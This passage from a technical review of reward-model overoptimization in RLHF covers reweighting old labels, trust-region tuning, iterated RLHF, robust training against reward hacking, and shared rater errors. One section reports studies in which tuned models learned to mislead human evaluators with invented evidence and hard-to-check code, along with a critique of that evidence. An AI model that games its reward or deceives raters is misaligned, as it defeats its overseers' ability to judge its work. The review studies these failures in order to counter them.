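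The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues are more relevant to preference tuning than cases of agents cheating on tests with a definite pass mark. Such tests are a different kind of reward from a model of human taste. The experiments confirm that proxies still fail when policies are optimized against them, but the largest proxy had 14 billion parameters and the largest tuned policy had 8 billion, much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

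## Measuring trust again as the policy moves

A developer who keeps tuning a policy has to keep checking whether the proxy reward still works. Labels on the reference policy's answers can help if the developer gives more weight to answers that have become more common, but the labels quickly become less useful as the policy moves away from the reference.

### What old labels are worth

Coverage is the extent to which the labelled answers include those the tuned policy now gives. Suppose people have scored $n$ answers from the reference policy, and the developer wants to know the proxy's average error on the new policy's answers. Weighting each old answer by $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the factor by which tuning changed its probability, gives an unbiased estimate. But a few answers with very large weights then dominate the average. If the weights are unrelated to the errors, the estimate is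 only as precise as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]} = \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}$$

fresh labels. The second step holds because $w$ averages 1 under the reference policy and its variance there is the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence sets an upper limit on this number. The mean of $w^2$ under the reference policy equals the mean of $w$ under the new one, and a mean is never smaller than the exponential of the mean logarithm, so

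$$1+\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] \;\ge\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w]} = e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

At a KL divergence of 5, 10,000 labels are worth at most $10{,}000/e^5 \approx 67$. Comparisons lose value faster, because both answers need a weight and the two weights multiply.

| KL divergence | Most that 10,000 scored answers are worth | Most that 10,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,065 | 3,679 |
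| 1 | 3,679 | 1,353 |
| 2 | 1,353 | 183 |
| 5 | 67 | 0.5 |

The true number can be far below the limit. If a policy starts to give a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but 10,000 scored answers are now worth about 99 from the new policy. The 10,000 probably don't include that rare answer.

Real tuning runs have moved the policy much further than the table shows. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average ratio of new to old probabilities exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic project. No affordable number of old labels would give a usable estimate after reweighting by ratios that large.

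Debiased DPO, which subtracts the measured distortion in AI labels from the training loss, uses weights of this kind. If the AI-labelled answers come from a policy at a KL divergence of 5 from the one that wrote the human-labelled answers, 10,000 human-labelled pairs contribute less to the correction than one fresh pair would. The AI labels keep their full value, so the loss looks precise even though its bias is almost uncorrected. In DIPO, the other method from Xia and colleagues, the weights depend on the policy still being trained. If the reference policy wrote the labelled answers, one of the two ratios cancels and each pair counts in both orders, so at the same divergence the 10,000 pairs are worth at most about 135 fresh ones.

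These numbers apply to reweighting, which uses each label only as evidence about the answer that was labeled. A reward model can do better because it generalizes. If it learns from old answers that people dislike invented sources, it may also recognize invented sources in new answers, but we can't tell from the effective number of labels whether it does.

### Reweighting the reward model

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies such weights to training the reward model itself. A reward model that can't represent human judgment exactly has to make some errors, and ordinary training puts them mostly on responses the reference policy rarely produces. The method trains the policy for a while, retrains the reward model on the same labels with each pair weighted by the current policy's probabilities, and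 then continues training the policy. It also replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy.

Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$, so if $W$ is ten times larger, offsetting it takes about 100 times as many labels. They therefore flattened the weights in the language model tests by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of $e^{50}$ into about 1.05, which leaves the pairs almost equally weighted.

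The policies nevertheless improved. A gold reward model compared their answers with reference answers. Across six combinations of model and task, the method with two retrainings raised the win rate by 3 to 28 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and made the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57% to 70%.

An ablation with one run per variant suggests that the weights contribute little to the improvement. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the reference policy in the KL penalty raised the win rate to 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full gain. Ackermann and colleagues checked that weakening the original penalty could not match the full method. But the ablation has no variant that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it can't separate the effect of the weights from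 that of retraining.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model during PPO, using the current policy's answers but no new preferences. This sped up training and improved results on a separate safety test. Such methods can make better use of old judgments, but their scores for a new kind of answer that nobody has judged are still guesses about what people would think.

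### A trust region for tuning

Fresh human labels remove the guesswork, and the engineers' trust region offers a way to decide when to buy them. Its ratio test compares the actual improvement with the predicted one after every step. For preference tuning, one round could go like this:

1. Tune the current policy $\pi_k$ against the proxy until its KL divergence from $\pi_k$ reaches a limit $\delta$.
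2. Let both policies answer a random set of new prompts, and compute the win rate that the proxy predicts for the new policy, $p_{\text{proxy}}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is the average of $\sigma(g(x,y_{\text{new}})-g(x,y_{\text{old}}))$.
3. Have people compare the same answers, which gives a measured win rate $p_{\text{human}}$.
4. Compute the ratio of measured to predicted gain:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{human}} - 0.5}{p_{\text{proxy}} - 0.5}$$

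5. Keep or reject the new policy, adjust $\delta$, add the new labels to the reward model's training data, and start again.

Suppose the proxy predicts a win rate of 60%, and the developer uses the engineers' usual cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.75.

| Measured win rate | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.9 | Keep the new policy and raise the limit |
| 54% | 0.4 | Keep the new policy and the limit |
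| 50.5% | 0.05 | Keep the new policy at most provisionally and lower the limit |
| 47% | −0.3 | Go back to the old policy and lower the limit |

A low ratio can mean that the policy moved too far or that the reward model is wrong even near the old policy. To tell these apart, the developer can save a checkpoint halfway through the step and have people compare it with the old policy too. If the checkpoint improved as predicted, a shorter step should help. If it also improved less than predicted, the developer needs to retrain the reward model before moving the policy.

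Repeating the measurement is affordable. At a dollar per label, ten rounds of 400 human comparisons cost about 4,000 dollars. Using an AI judge as a control variate can reduce the number of labels needed for the same precision, provided that the developer remeasures the judge's correlation with human labels each round.

Most of the convergence proof doesn't apply here because it requires the proxy's slope to match that of the human reward, and a reward model retrained on a few hundred labels matches it only roughly. If the model still favours longer answers where people want shorter ones, steps of every size will fail.

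Noise causes a second problem that exact simulations don't have. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so at a predicted gain of 10 points the ratio has a standard error of 0.25. If the developer responds to a bad step by taking a shorter one that halves the predicted gain, they need 1,600 comparisons to measure the ratio as precisely as before. A policy no better than the old one will also win more than half of the comparisons about half the time, by luck. Requiring a measured win rate of 54% lowers that chance to about 5%, but it also rejects many small, real improvements.

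Even a series of correct decisions may not improve the policy overall. Win rates need not be transitive, so a policy can beat its predecessor in every round and still lose to the policy from five rounds earlier. Occasional comparisons with the original reference policy would catch this. The procedure is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum, but it limits how far a bad proxy can move the policy before people see the result.

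### What fresh labels have achieved

Bai and colleagues already worked in rounds in 2022. They updated their preference models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and reported that this improved both the data and the models. Gao and colleagues estimated how much such rounds should help. They assumed that their curve for reinforcement learning keeps the same coefficients in every round and that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds then gives

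$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so the gain over a single round is $b\,d\log k$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ and a distance of 10, four rounds raise the gold reward from 5.4 to 8.2. The second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, since it would promise unlimited reward, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very short ones.

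*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) explains that updating more often improves the result, but retraining the reward model and the policy from scratch each time takes too much compute. Its algorithm instead makes small updates to both as new choices arrive.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most systematic test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new answers from the latest policy, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and then trained a 410-million-parameter policy on the reward model's scores. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization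 remained in every setting they tried.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. According to the reweighting formula, labels from the first round should have been nearly worthless by then. They still helped, which is good evidence that what reward models learn from old answers carries over to new ones. When the models were small, averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their parameters, did no better than using the latest model alone. Combinations of larger models came closer to the results from keeping all the labels.

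Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the last policy, training never recovered from early overoptimization, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the last policy and the model that policy was trained from worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

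A trust region also continues from the last policy, but this result doesn't show that it would fail. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, and kept the result however bad it was. A ratio test would have rejected those policies. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the last policy successfully, probably because their reward model had learned from about 278,000 comparisons and its errors did less harm to the policy from the start. Neither experiment used human judgments to decide whether to accept a step, so the trust region for tuning remains untested.

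*RLHF Workflow* describes an iterated form of DPO that collects new answers from the current policies but no new human judgments. Because human labels would have been too expensive, a preference model trained beforehand on public datasets labels the answers. This fixes the coverage of DPO's training pairs but doesn't correct the preference model's errors on the new answers, and more rounds give the policy more opportunities to exploit those errors.

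### Policy gradients that keep the expensive objective

A method from robotics uses the scarce feedback in every update, so the cheap source alone can't push the policy in the wrong direction. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO with the control variate that the engineers use for averages. For each action, PPO computes a number $X$ that depends on how much better than expected the action turned out, and it changes the policy along the gradient of the average $X$. The new method averages $X$ over steps in a detailed simulator. It uses a crude simulator, which runs both paired steps and many extra ones, only to reduce noise in that average, and this works only if the paired values are correlated. To pair them, the method resets the crude simulator to a state recorded in the detailed one and uses the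 same random noise to choose the robot's actions in both. The two runs still drift apart, so it resets the crude one again every few steps.

The method refits the control variate's coefficient $\alpha$ as the policy changes, even between small updates on the same batch. It then checks that the correlation differs from zero at 90% confidence and that the corrected values vary less than the expensive ones alone. If either check fails, it sets $\alpha$ to zero, so the update uses only expensive data.

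A second version also divides the budget between low-fidelity and high-fidelity runs. Before each round of data collection, it applies the multifidelity Monte Carlo allocation rule to a running estimate of the correlation, but it never schedules fewer low-fidelity runs than high-fidelity ones. When the two numbers are equal, the update ignores the low-fidelity data, but the method keeps collecting pairs so that it can detect a recovery in the correlation.

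The hardest task was making a simulated humanoid robot walk over rough ground. At the three smallest budgets there, the method matched or beat PPO trained on 16 times as much data from the detailed simulator. Across four tasks and four budgets, it beat PPO trained only on detailed-simulator data in 14 of 16 settings and was never clearly worse. The version that divides the budget won in all 16, with each crude run counted as a tenth of a detailed one. On the easier tasks, where a policy from the crude simulator already worked well, methods that trained directly on the crude simulator's data gained more.

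For estimating a plain average, a 16-fold saving would require a correlation of about 0.97. Learning may not need a correlation that high, because PPO collapsed only when the noise in its gradients passed a threshold. A moderate cut in noise could therefore be enough to get a robot walking instead of staying on its knees.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that picked up cubes. With four real attempts per update, its success rate rose from 40% to 92%, while PPO on real data alone reached 55%. Each method had only three runs. In simulation, removing the checks made the control variate increase the variance in most iterations, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Removing the refitting as well made learning collapse at one of the two budgets tested.

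The same estimator would suit text in one respect, because a person and a reward model can judge exactly the same answer, so the two halves of a pair can't diverge. In the robot version, the paired crude runs start from states in the detailed simulator and the extra runs do not, so the correction may not average exactly zero, which would bias the estimate. With text, drawing the extra answers from the same policy on the same kind of prompt would avoid that bias.

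But in preference tuning, the reward model normally defines the objective, so the policy can raise that objective by exploiting the reward model's errors. In the robot method, the crude simulator never defines the objective. Its contribution averages zero, apart from the small bias in the pairing, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting it. Using this method for preference tuning would require human labels in every update. A run of 500 updates with 64 labels each would need 32,000 labels, and people would have to supply them while the training waits. A reward model with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce that number by at most a quarter.

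### Training against the worst reward that fits the correlation

A developer who can't afford labels during training might instead train for the worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu and colleagues, turns its worst-case bound on the true improvement into a training objective. The policy maximizes its performance under the worst true reward that has the measured correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. That reward gives low values to behaviour that has become more common than its proxy score justifies. If the policy multiplies each answer's probability by exactly $1 + c\,z_g$, where $z_g$ is the standardized proxy reward, the bound's penalty for leaving the reference policy vanishes, and every true reward with that correlation improves by $\rho c$. But probabilities can't be negative, so $c$ must be small.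 If the lowest proxy score is three standard deviations below average, $c$ can be at most 1/3, and with a correlation of 0.5 the guaranteed gain is 0.17 standard deviations.

The tests used traffic, pandemic, insulin, tomato-watering and chatbot tasks like those in the earlier reward-hacking experiments. The table compares the average true reward with the average under Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty. The last column gives the worst-case reward in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

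| Task | Correlation assumed | Reference policy | Chi-squared penalty | Robust training | Worst case after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | – |

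Robust training beat the reference policy on all five tasks, but it beat the chi-squared penalty on only two, which did not include the chatbot. The comparison slightly favors the penalty, because the chi-squared runs used the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Robust training had a clearer advantage in the worst case, where it generally did better than the penalty. But the worst-case figures in the table are all negative. An unchanged policy would have scored zero, so training did not find the optimum of its own objective, and none of these four policies came with a guarantee of improvement.

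The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, rather than measuring the correlation. In the tomato task, assuming 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.2 and 0.6 gave 6.7, but 0.7 and 0.1 each gave less than 0.2, far below the reference policy. They suggest a moderate value when nothing better is available.

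When some true rewards are available, they propose estimating the correlation from a sample and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 scored answers and a measured correlation of 0.5, the lower end is about 0.34. Using the lower end allows for sampling error but not for flaws that the sample missed. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, a sample that missed it gave a correlation of exactly 1, which removes the penalty and makes robust training the same as ordinary training on the proxy.

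Liu and colleagues list the fixed correlation and reference policy as limitations. A trust-region method could update both. After each accepted step, the new policy would become the reference, which resets the chi-squared divergence to zero, and people would score some of its answers so the developer could re-estimate the correlation. They would have to give scores as well as preferences, because the bound uses the correlation between rewards for single answers, and a choice between two answers doesn't show how good either one is.

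## When the human judgment is wrong too

When a proxy reward fails, the usual remedy is to collect human labels on the new policy's answers. Raters are sometimes wrong, and corrections based on their wrong labels are wrong too. Every method so far has ignored this by treating the labels as the truth. Whether more labels help depends on whether different raters make the same mistakes.

### Random and shared errors

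Write a rater's score for an answer as

$$h = r + s + e$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $s$ is an error that raters have in common, and $e$ is this rater's own error, which averages zero. A slip of the mouse belongs to $e$. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, that preference belongs to $s$. As with an ensemble of reward models, averaging over more of the same raters reduces $e$ but leaves $s$ unchanged.

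Agreement rates show how large $e$ is but reveal little about $s$, because two raters who share an error agree about it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020), paid labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best on the easiest.

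On balanced comparisons, 73% agreement is a correlation of 0.46 between two raters, so even a perfect judge has a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$ with one rater's labels. Averaging several raters raises this limit. If $c$ is the correlation between two raters, the limit for the average of $k$ raters is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,c}{1+(k-1)\,c}}$$

which comes to 0.85 for three raters. The higher limit isn't always worth paying for. To estimate a win rate, a first label on a new comparison reduces the variance more than a second label on an old one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises mixing human and AI labels only for qualities on which people agree substantially.

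Some disagreement depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the crowdworkers and the screened experts who labelled MultiPref, the dataset behind HyPER. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. The 2,885 were probably the easier comparisons. Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed half the time, with ties counted as a separate answer. Both groups' labels ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha estimates that with ten models over the same range, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time.

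Inconsistent raters can also err in the same direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why a shared error raises the correlation

Suppose the proxy has the same shared error as the raters, so that $g = r + s + e_g$. Let all the components be independent, with variances $v_r$, $v_s$, $v_h$ (for the rater's own error) and $v_g$ (for the proxy's). The squared correlation that a developer measures, and the proxy's squared correlation with the true reward, are

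$$\rho_{gh}^2 = \frac{(v_r+v_s)^2}{(v_r+v_s+v_h)(v_r+v_s+v_g)}, \qquad \rho_{gr}^2 = \frac{v_r}{v_r+v_s+v_g}$$

Let true quality have variance $v_r = 1$, the error shared by the rater and the proxy have variance $v_s = 1$, and their separate errors have variances $v_h = 0.5$ for the rater and $v_g = 0.5$ for the proxy. The developer then measures a squared correlation of 0.64 between the proxy and the rater, but the proxy's squared correlation with the truth is only 0.40. If the rater and the proxy had entirely separate errors of the same total size, the developer would measure 0.16. Raters' random errors lower the measured figure, and shared errors raise it. The measured figure overstates the proxy's accuracy whenever $v_h < v_s(1 + v_s/v_r)$.

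The control variate correction can't remove the shared error $s$, because it relies on the gap between the two sources, $h - g = e - e_g$, in which $s$ cancels. The expected value of the corrected estimate is $\mathbb{E}[r] + \mathbb{E}[s]$ whatever the coefficient. In the earlier example with a budget of 1,000 human labels, a judge with a correlation of 0.7 cut the variance by 39%. If people and the judge both overrate the new model by five percentage points, the same judge cuts the mean squared error by less than 4%.

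A reward model trained on these raters will probably reproduce their errors. The raters regularly prefer confident answers, so the model learns that preference too. More labels from the same people only bring the model closer to $r+s$.

An AI judge that never saw those labels may still make the same errors. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. Jha suggests that the judges' training data may have come from crowdworkers, but could not check this. AI judges also share errors with each other, so *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) values a nine-judge panel at about two independent votes, the number that an average error correlation of 0.44 would produce.

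### Models that learn to convince raters

A policy tuned on $r+s$ can raise its reward by increasing $s$. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this would fool people and not only the reward model. In one task, a policy picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a policy wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers checked these judgments against the verdicts of readers with no time limit for the question task, and against an average of 34 unit tests per problem for the programming task.

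They tuned 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

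The tuned policies invented more convincing evidence on the questions and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The tuned programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untuned model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

The programming proxy was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The correlation for true correctness was only 0.49. A developer who chose a reward by its correlation with these evaluators would therefore have preferred the two easy tests to the full set. If the evaluators' errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts would have been $0.49^2$, or 0.24. More than half of their agreement must have come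 from something other than correctness.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs caused much of the effect. In the question task, the reward models never received the passage, and the policy received too little of it to work out the answer in almost nine out of ten cases. Chandna et al. fixed these bugs for the general reward model and also switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared.

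The effect also disappeared when they reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the other changes, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy, whose prompts were cut off about a third of the time. Wen and colleagues reply that hurried raters can't check a long passage either, so withholding it from the reward model is realistic, but that doesn't justify withholding it from the policy. The original experiment shows that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect correctness may become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary preference tuning.

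### When the cheap source is more accurate

The programming task also reverses the usual order, because the cheap signal is more accurate than the human judgment. Evaluators misjudged 31% of the programs even before tuning, while the unit tests cost almost nothing to run. The tests define correctness in this experiment, although a program can pass them and still be wrong on other inputs. Proof checkers are a clearer case because they verify every step of a formal proof, which a tired reader can't do reliably. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

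The evidence for AI judges is less direct. HyPER's results suggested that GPT-4 rated some comparisons better than humans did, but they are based on a benchmark score, not a careful check of each label.

The usual correction makes the estimate worse when the proxy is more accurate than the human judgments. Suppose a policy's programs pass accurate tests 50% of the time, but raters approve 60% of them. Prediction-powered inference treats the ten-point gap as bias in the tests and moves the estimate to 60%. Mikkola and colleagues' safeguard in rMFBO has the same weakness, because it falls back on the primary source even if that source is a hurried rater.

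Even within a single answer, the more reliable signal may depend on what is being judged. Tests are better at showing whether a program works, but people are better at judging whether a colleague could maintain it.

### Methods without a fixed ranking

Engineers have methods for combining sources that they can't rank by accuracy. According to *MISO-wiLDCosts* (2021), a ranking requires unbiased sources with independent noise, and it implies that after an accurate query at some point, less accurate sources add no information there. Lam, Allaire and Willcox (2015), in *Multifidelity Optimization using Statistical Surrogate Modeling for Non-Hierarchical Information Sources*, drop these requirements. They fit a separate Gaussian process to each source, with an uncertainty that varies from point to point, and combine the predictions. When errors are independent, the standard method weights each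 source by the inverse of its variance. If one of two sources has half the standard deviation of the other, it gets 80% of the weight, and at a different point the weights can be reversed.

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, use one joint model. Each source $\ell$ gives the target $f$ plus its own discrepancy,

$$f_\ell(x) = f(x) + \delta_\ell(x)$$

and $f$ and every $\delta_\ell$ are Gaussian processes. A result from any source then updates the estimate of $f$, and through it the predictions for all the other sources. The next query is the one with the largest expected improvement in the best predicted value, divided by its cost. A second version lets the sources within a group share part of their error. One of their examples is laboratory workers with the same training. In preference tuning, the raters and a reward model trained on their labels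 would form one group, and unit tests would belong to another.

These methods still need some ground truth. For any function $c(x)$,

$$f_\ell(x) = \big[f(x) + c(x)\big] + \big[\delta_\ell(x) - c(x)\big]$$

so if every source is biased, the same data fit a target of $f$ and a target of $f+c$. Only the prior assumptions favour one over the other. Poloczek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that one source observes the target without bias, though possibly with noise. A developer would have to choose that source for each quality being judged, for example tests for whether code works and careful readers for whether it is clear.

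### Experts as a third level

One reply is that ordinary ratings were never meant to be the top level. A developer can treat them as a middle source and buy a few expert judgments $t$ above them. With $m$ expert judgments, $n$ ordinary labels and $N$ AI labels on nested samples, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\mu = \bar t_m + \alpha_1(\bar h_n - \bar h_m) + \alpha_2(\bar g_N - \bar g_n)$$

An estimate corrected with expert judgments has the experts' average as its expected value, so it removes any error that the raters and the proxy share, unless the experts share it too. If experts and raters disagree on a quarter of comparisons, about 400 expert judgments are enough to measure a five-point bias in the raters with a standard error of 2.5 points.

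The middle level may then save little. Suppose ordinary labels cost a twentieth as much as expert labels and their correlation with expert labels is 0.49, the same as between the programming evaluators' verdicts and correctness. Under the allocation rule, adding ordinary labels to the expert ones would reduce the variance by only 4% for the same budget. If the correlation were 0.8, the reduction would be 39%.

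Expert judgments can also measure the raters' error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* how to recover the true share of correct answers from the share $q$ that raters approve. If raters approve a fraction $a$ of correct answers and $b$ of incorrect ones, the true share is $(q-b)/(a-b)$.

But tuning can change $b$. Say half of a policy's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 60% overall. If tuning raises the approval of wrong answers to 48%, overall approval rises to 69%, even though still only half the answers are right. Correcting for rater error with the old rates would give an estimate of 65% correct, while using rates measured on the new answers gives the right figure, 50%. The expert sample therefore needs to be renewed as the policy changes, as does the pilot sample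 for a proxy.

Expert checks are most useful when cheaper checks have stopped providing information. Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and AI checks approve right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 55% of the time. If the checks were independent, ten approvals would raise the chance to 99%. But suppose the checks share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, that favors half of the wrong labels. They approve those labels 80% of the time and the other wrong labels 30% of the time. Ten approvals then raise the chance only to 82%, and more checks can't raise it further.

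*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) tracks both explanations and decides when to get a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another check. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced expected loss by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two probabilities separately.

Instead of hiring experts, a developer can give ordinary raters help, such as AI-written critiques or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that misses the same errors as the proxy would also reintroduce the shared error. People can also discuss comparisons with each other. The researchers in the summarization project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but some of that agreement may come from persuasion rather than better judgment.

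Experts don't always share a single standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental health questions. Their reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect and 0.4 is a common minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

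Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but a larger group would not necessarily agree on a standard. Averaging their scores may reward answers that none of them would recommend. In such cases, the error of any cheaper source is undefined until the developer chooses whose standard the reward should represent.
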